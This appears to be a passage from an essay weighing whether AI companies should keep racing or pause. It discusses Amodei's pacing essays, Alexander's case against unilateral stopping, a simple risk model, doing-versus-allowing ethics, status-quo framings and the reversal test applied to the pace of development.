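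Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will go well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that one or two years would be enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. The group wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to reach a deal with China. Development would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

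### If a rival would build it anyway

Companies often defend staying in the race by saying that someone else would build superintelligence if they didn't. The forum post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes people who think capitalism, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable, and who conclude that their own company or country should build it first. Amodei argues that Anthropic makes AI safer than it would be if the company did not exist, because rivals copy its safety practices. He concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

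Scott Alexander defended a version of this argument in his autumn 2026 essay "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander defines it as the view that safety-minded companies and countries must stop even if they expect others to carry on, and that safety-minded employees should resign (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

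Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it will probably fail. His fallback, Plan C, is for safety-minded companies to build up a lead, pause together just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and use the lead to make one system safe. They would release it just before less careful companies caught up. If the safety-minded companies stopped now, they would have no lead to use. Decker's *Three Points on AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, similarly argues that trailing companies would catch up and take more risks. In June, Anthropic gave the same warning about stopping alone, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

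Irving replied that Alexander had attacked a strawman. In Irving's plan, one company pauses and resumes training if nobody follows, so it risks only part of its lead. It can also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. Irving thinks Alexander underestimates how hard the alternative is, in which companies promise to pause if others do. Each company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others had stopped, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

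A simple model shows what they disagree about. Let c be the risk of catastrophe if the company carries on, s the risk if it stops and nobody follows, and a the risk if everyone stops. If f is the chance that the others follow, stopping lowers the overall risk when:

f × a + (1 − f) × s < c, so f > (s − c) / (s − a)

Suppose c is 20%, s is 25% and a is 5%. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance that others follow is above 25%. If resuming after a few months keeps s down to 21%, as Irving's plan might, that chance only has to exceed about 6%. And if stopping alone would reduce the risk by slowing the field down, the company should stop even if nobody follows. Mowshowitz leans towards this last view, arguing that racing uses up valuable time and that resignations help raise the alarm. The order of events in September fits the claim about resignations, though Amodei gave other reasons for his essay.

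The model covers only the size of the risk. Mowshowitz also says that building something that might kill everyone seems evil under deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. On that view, it is wrong for a company to endanger everyone, even to stop a rival from endangering them more.

Vitalik (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a related objection in *Contra Scott on SURA*, arguing that Plan C amounts to racing because "we are the good guys". In his view, people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and every company can persuade itself that it is the careful one. Alexander could answer that his rule is narrower, since companies should race under it only if they really are more careful and bargaining has failed. The rule is reasonable in principle, but the companies applying it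 could make a great deal of money by concluding that they qualify.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that a failed bargain doesn't oblige the better side to surrender. Alexander would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting, or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, so a group of citizens prepares to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace thinks the government should arrest both groups.

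Pace's comparison seems closer about who bears the risk, because AI companies endanger people who have joined neither side, while Ukraine's army mainly endangers the invaders. Nuclear weapons are Alexander's best example, since they threaten bystanders and many people still think a country may keep them. But a country can keep them for decades without using them, whereas Plan C ends with releasing a superintelligence.

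The philosophy of doing and allowing gives mixed support to the defence. The Gestapo officer killed his prisoner even though a colleague would otherwise have done so. On Unruh's approach, however, what matters is whether an act raises anyone's risk, and a company that gets there first might raise nobody's if a rival is about to build something more dangerous. Suppose Ben is on his way to put a heavy rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, and Ann puts a lighter one there first so that there is no room for his. She makes the drivers safer, but it matters whether she could have called the police. Similarly, the defence is weak for a company that has not seriously tried to get everyone to stop.

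Whether such an attempt would work is partly a practical question. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says the hard questions are whether restraint would be feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries. People debating a pause often skip these questions. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander's imaginary supporter proposes that America and China both stop training new models while people keep using the existing ones. The opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused.

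### Staying in the race

For a company developing AI, staying in the race is closer to an action and stopping is closer to an omission, though the words suggest the reverse. Each new model requires the company to buy chips, assign staff and start a training run, and it stops by no longer doing these things. On Foot's account, people who keep a harmful sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped also do harm. Continuing to build is therefore not an omission just because the company was already building.

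Anthropic's latest delay is an example. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Amodei calls this a delay and StanislavKrym calls it a pause, but either way Anthropic refrained from starting something. Likewise, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve the next one. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

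Governments have to act to stop AI development, so allowing it is an omission. An investor who keeps existing shares also does nothing, while one who buys newly issued shares helps pay for the next model. Critics who say that "we" are building a dangerous technology blur these differences, and most of the eight billion people at risk are not building it.

Norm theory may explain why stopping still feels like the bolder choice. Training the next model is normal for an AI company, so the theory predicts that a chief executive would expect to regret stopping and losing the race more than continuing and losing it. The evidence from football coaches suggests that a bad result can reverse this. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, carrying on as before may become the choice people expect to regret more.

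### Today's world and today's pace

Both sides can claim to be defending the status quo. Karpf describes "the current status quo" as a handful of companies racing for customers and investment, whereas a supporter of a pause may mean a world without superintelligence. Because AI progress is speeding up, there are at least three possibilities:

| Meaning of "status quo" | What would preserve it |
|---|---|
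| Today's world, without superintelligence | Stopping before anyone builds it |
| Today's rate of progress | Preventing any further acceleration |
| Today's course, on which progress keeps accelerating | Leaving the companies alone |

The first two describe something that exists now, and the third describes what will happen if nobody intervenes. It is therefore easy to accuse almost anyone of status quo bias, including opponents of superintelligence, who may be too attached to the present world, and opponents of regulation, who may be too attached to the present course.

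The forum writer wolajacy changes Yudkowsky and Soares's title, "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", to "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence with a baseline in which people continue to live as they do now, while wolajacy points out that everyone alive now will eventually die without superintelligence.

Polls can also build in a baseline. A 2025 Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 Americans found that 64% wanted superhuman AI delayed until it was proven safe, or never built. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, which the institute called the status quo. The results show that few Americans like the present race, but not whether they object to companies imposing a risk or to the size of that risk.

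The wording of such questions can affect the answers. In an earlier survey in the series that Alexander cites, the share of AI researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how the question described the disaster. To test the contrast between acting and not acting instead, researchers could give two groups the same risks and benefits, but tell one that a superintelligence will launch unless the government forbids it and the other that it will launch only if the government approves. If the groups gave different answers, the default would be influencing them.

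### The reversal test applied to pace

The reversal test for human enhancement can also apply to the pace of AI development. People who want slower progress and people like Andreessen who want faster progress both pass easily, because neither group believes the present pace is best. The burden of justifying the present pace falls on anyone who thinks both slowing down and speeding up would be bad.

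That burden looks heavy, because nobody has tuned the pace of AI development to get the best outcome. Competition, investment and the supply of chips largely determine the pace, and none of them responds reliably to how quickly safety research is progressing. Companies have little financial reason to consider the danger to people who are not their customers, which suggests that they go too fast. But they also don't earn money from every patient whom earlier cures would save, which suggests that they go too slowly. These two errors would cancel out only by coincidence.

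Amodei passes the test today because he wants to slow down. His earlier position is harder to defend if he also thought that faster progress would have been a mistake in 2023. He says extra time was little use then because the models were too primitive to study. If so, faster progress toward models worth studying might have been an advantage, unless society needed the time to prepare in other ways.

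Someone can still reject both changes for good reasons. As with rainfall, opposing two very large changes, such as a complete halt and a tenfold acceleration, is easy to justify. "Pace" also covers several quantities, so a person may want safety research to speed up and the training of new models to slow down. The right pace may change over time, as in Bostrom's plan to hurry towards AGI and pause on arrival. And if wolajacy is right that any pause would frighten investors away for years, a small slowdown may not be possible.

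A variation on the test separates delay from its cause. Suppose an earthquake closed several chip factories and set AI back by a year. If deaths from delay are the reason to oppose a one-year pause, the lost year would be a medical catastrophe, and governments should spend enormous sums to prevent it. An opponent of a pause who would not be troubled by that delay must be objecting to something other than those deaths, such as the power a ban would give to officials or the precedent it would set, and these may be good objections. Likewise, supporters of a pause who would not welcome the lost year, leaving aside the damage and injuries, need to explain what a deliberate pause would add.

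None of this can settle the argument from consent, because the reversal test applies only to judgments about consequences. People who say companies need permission to endanger everyone are not claiming that any particular pace of AI development has the best results. They could accept very fast progress if the public had agreed to it. Without that agreement, halving the present pace would not answer their objection, just as operating slowly would not excuse a surgeon who lacked the patient's consent.
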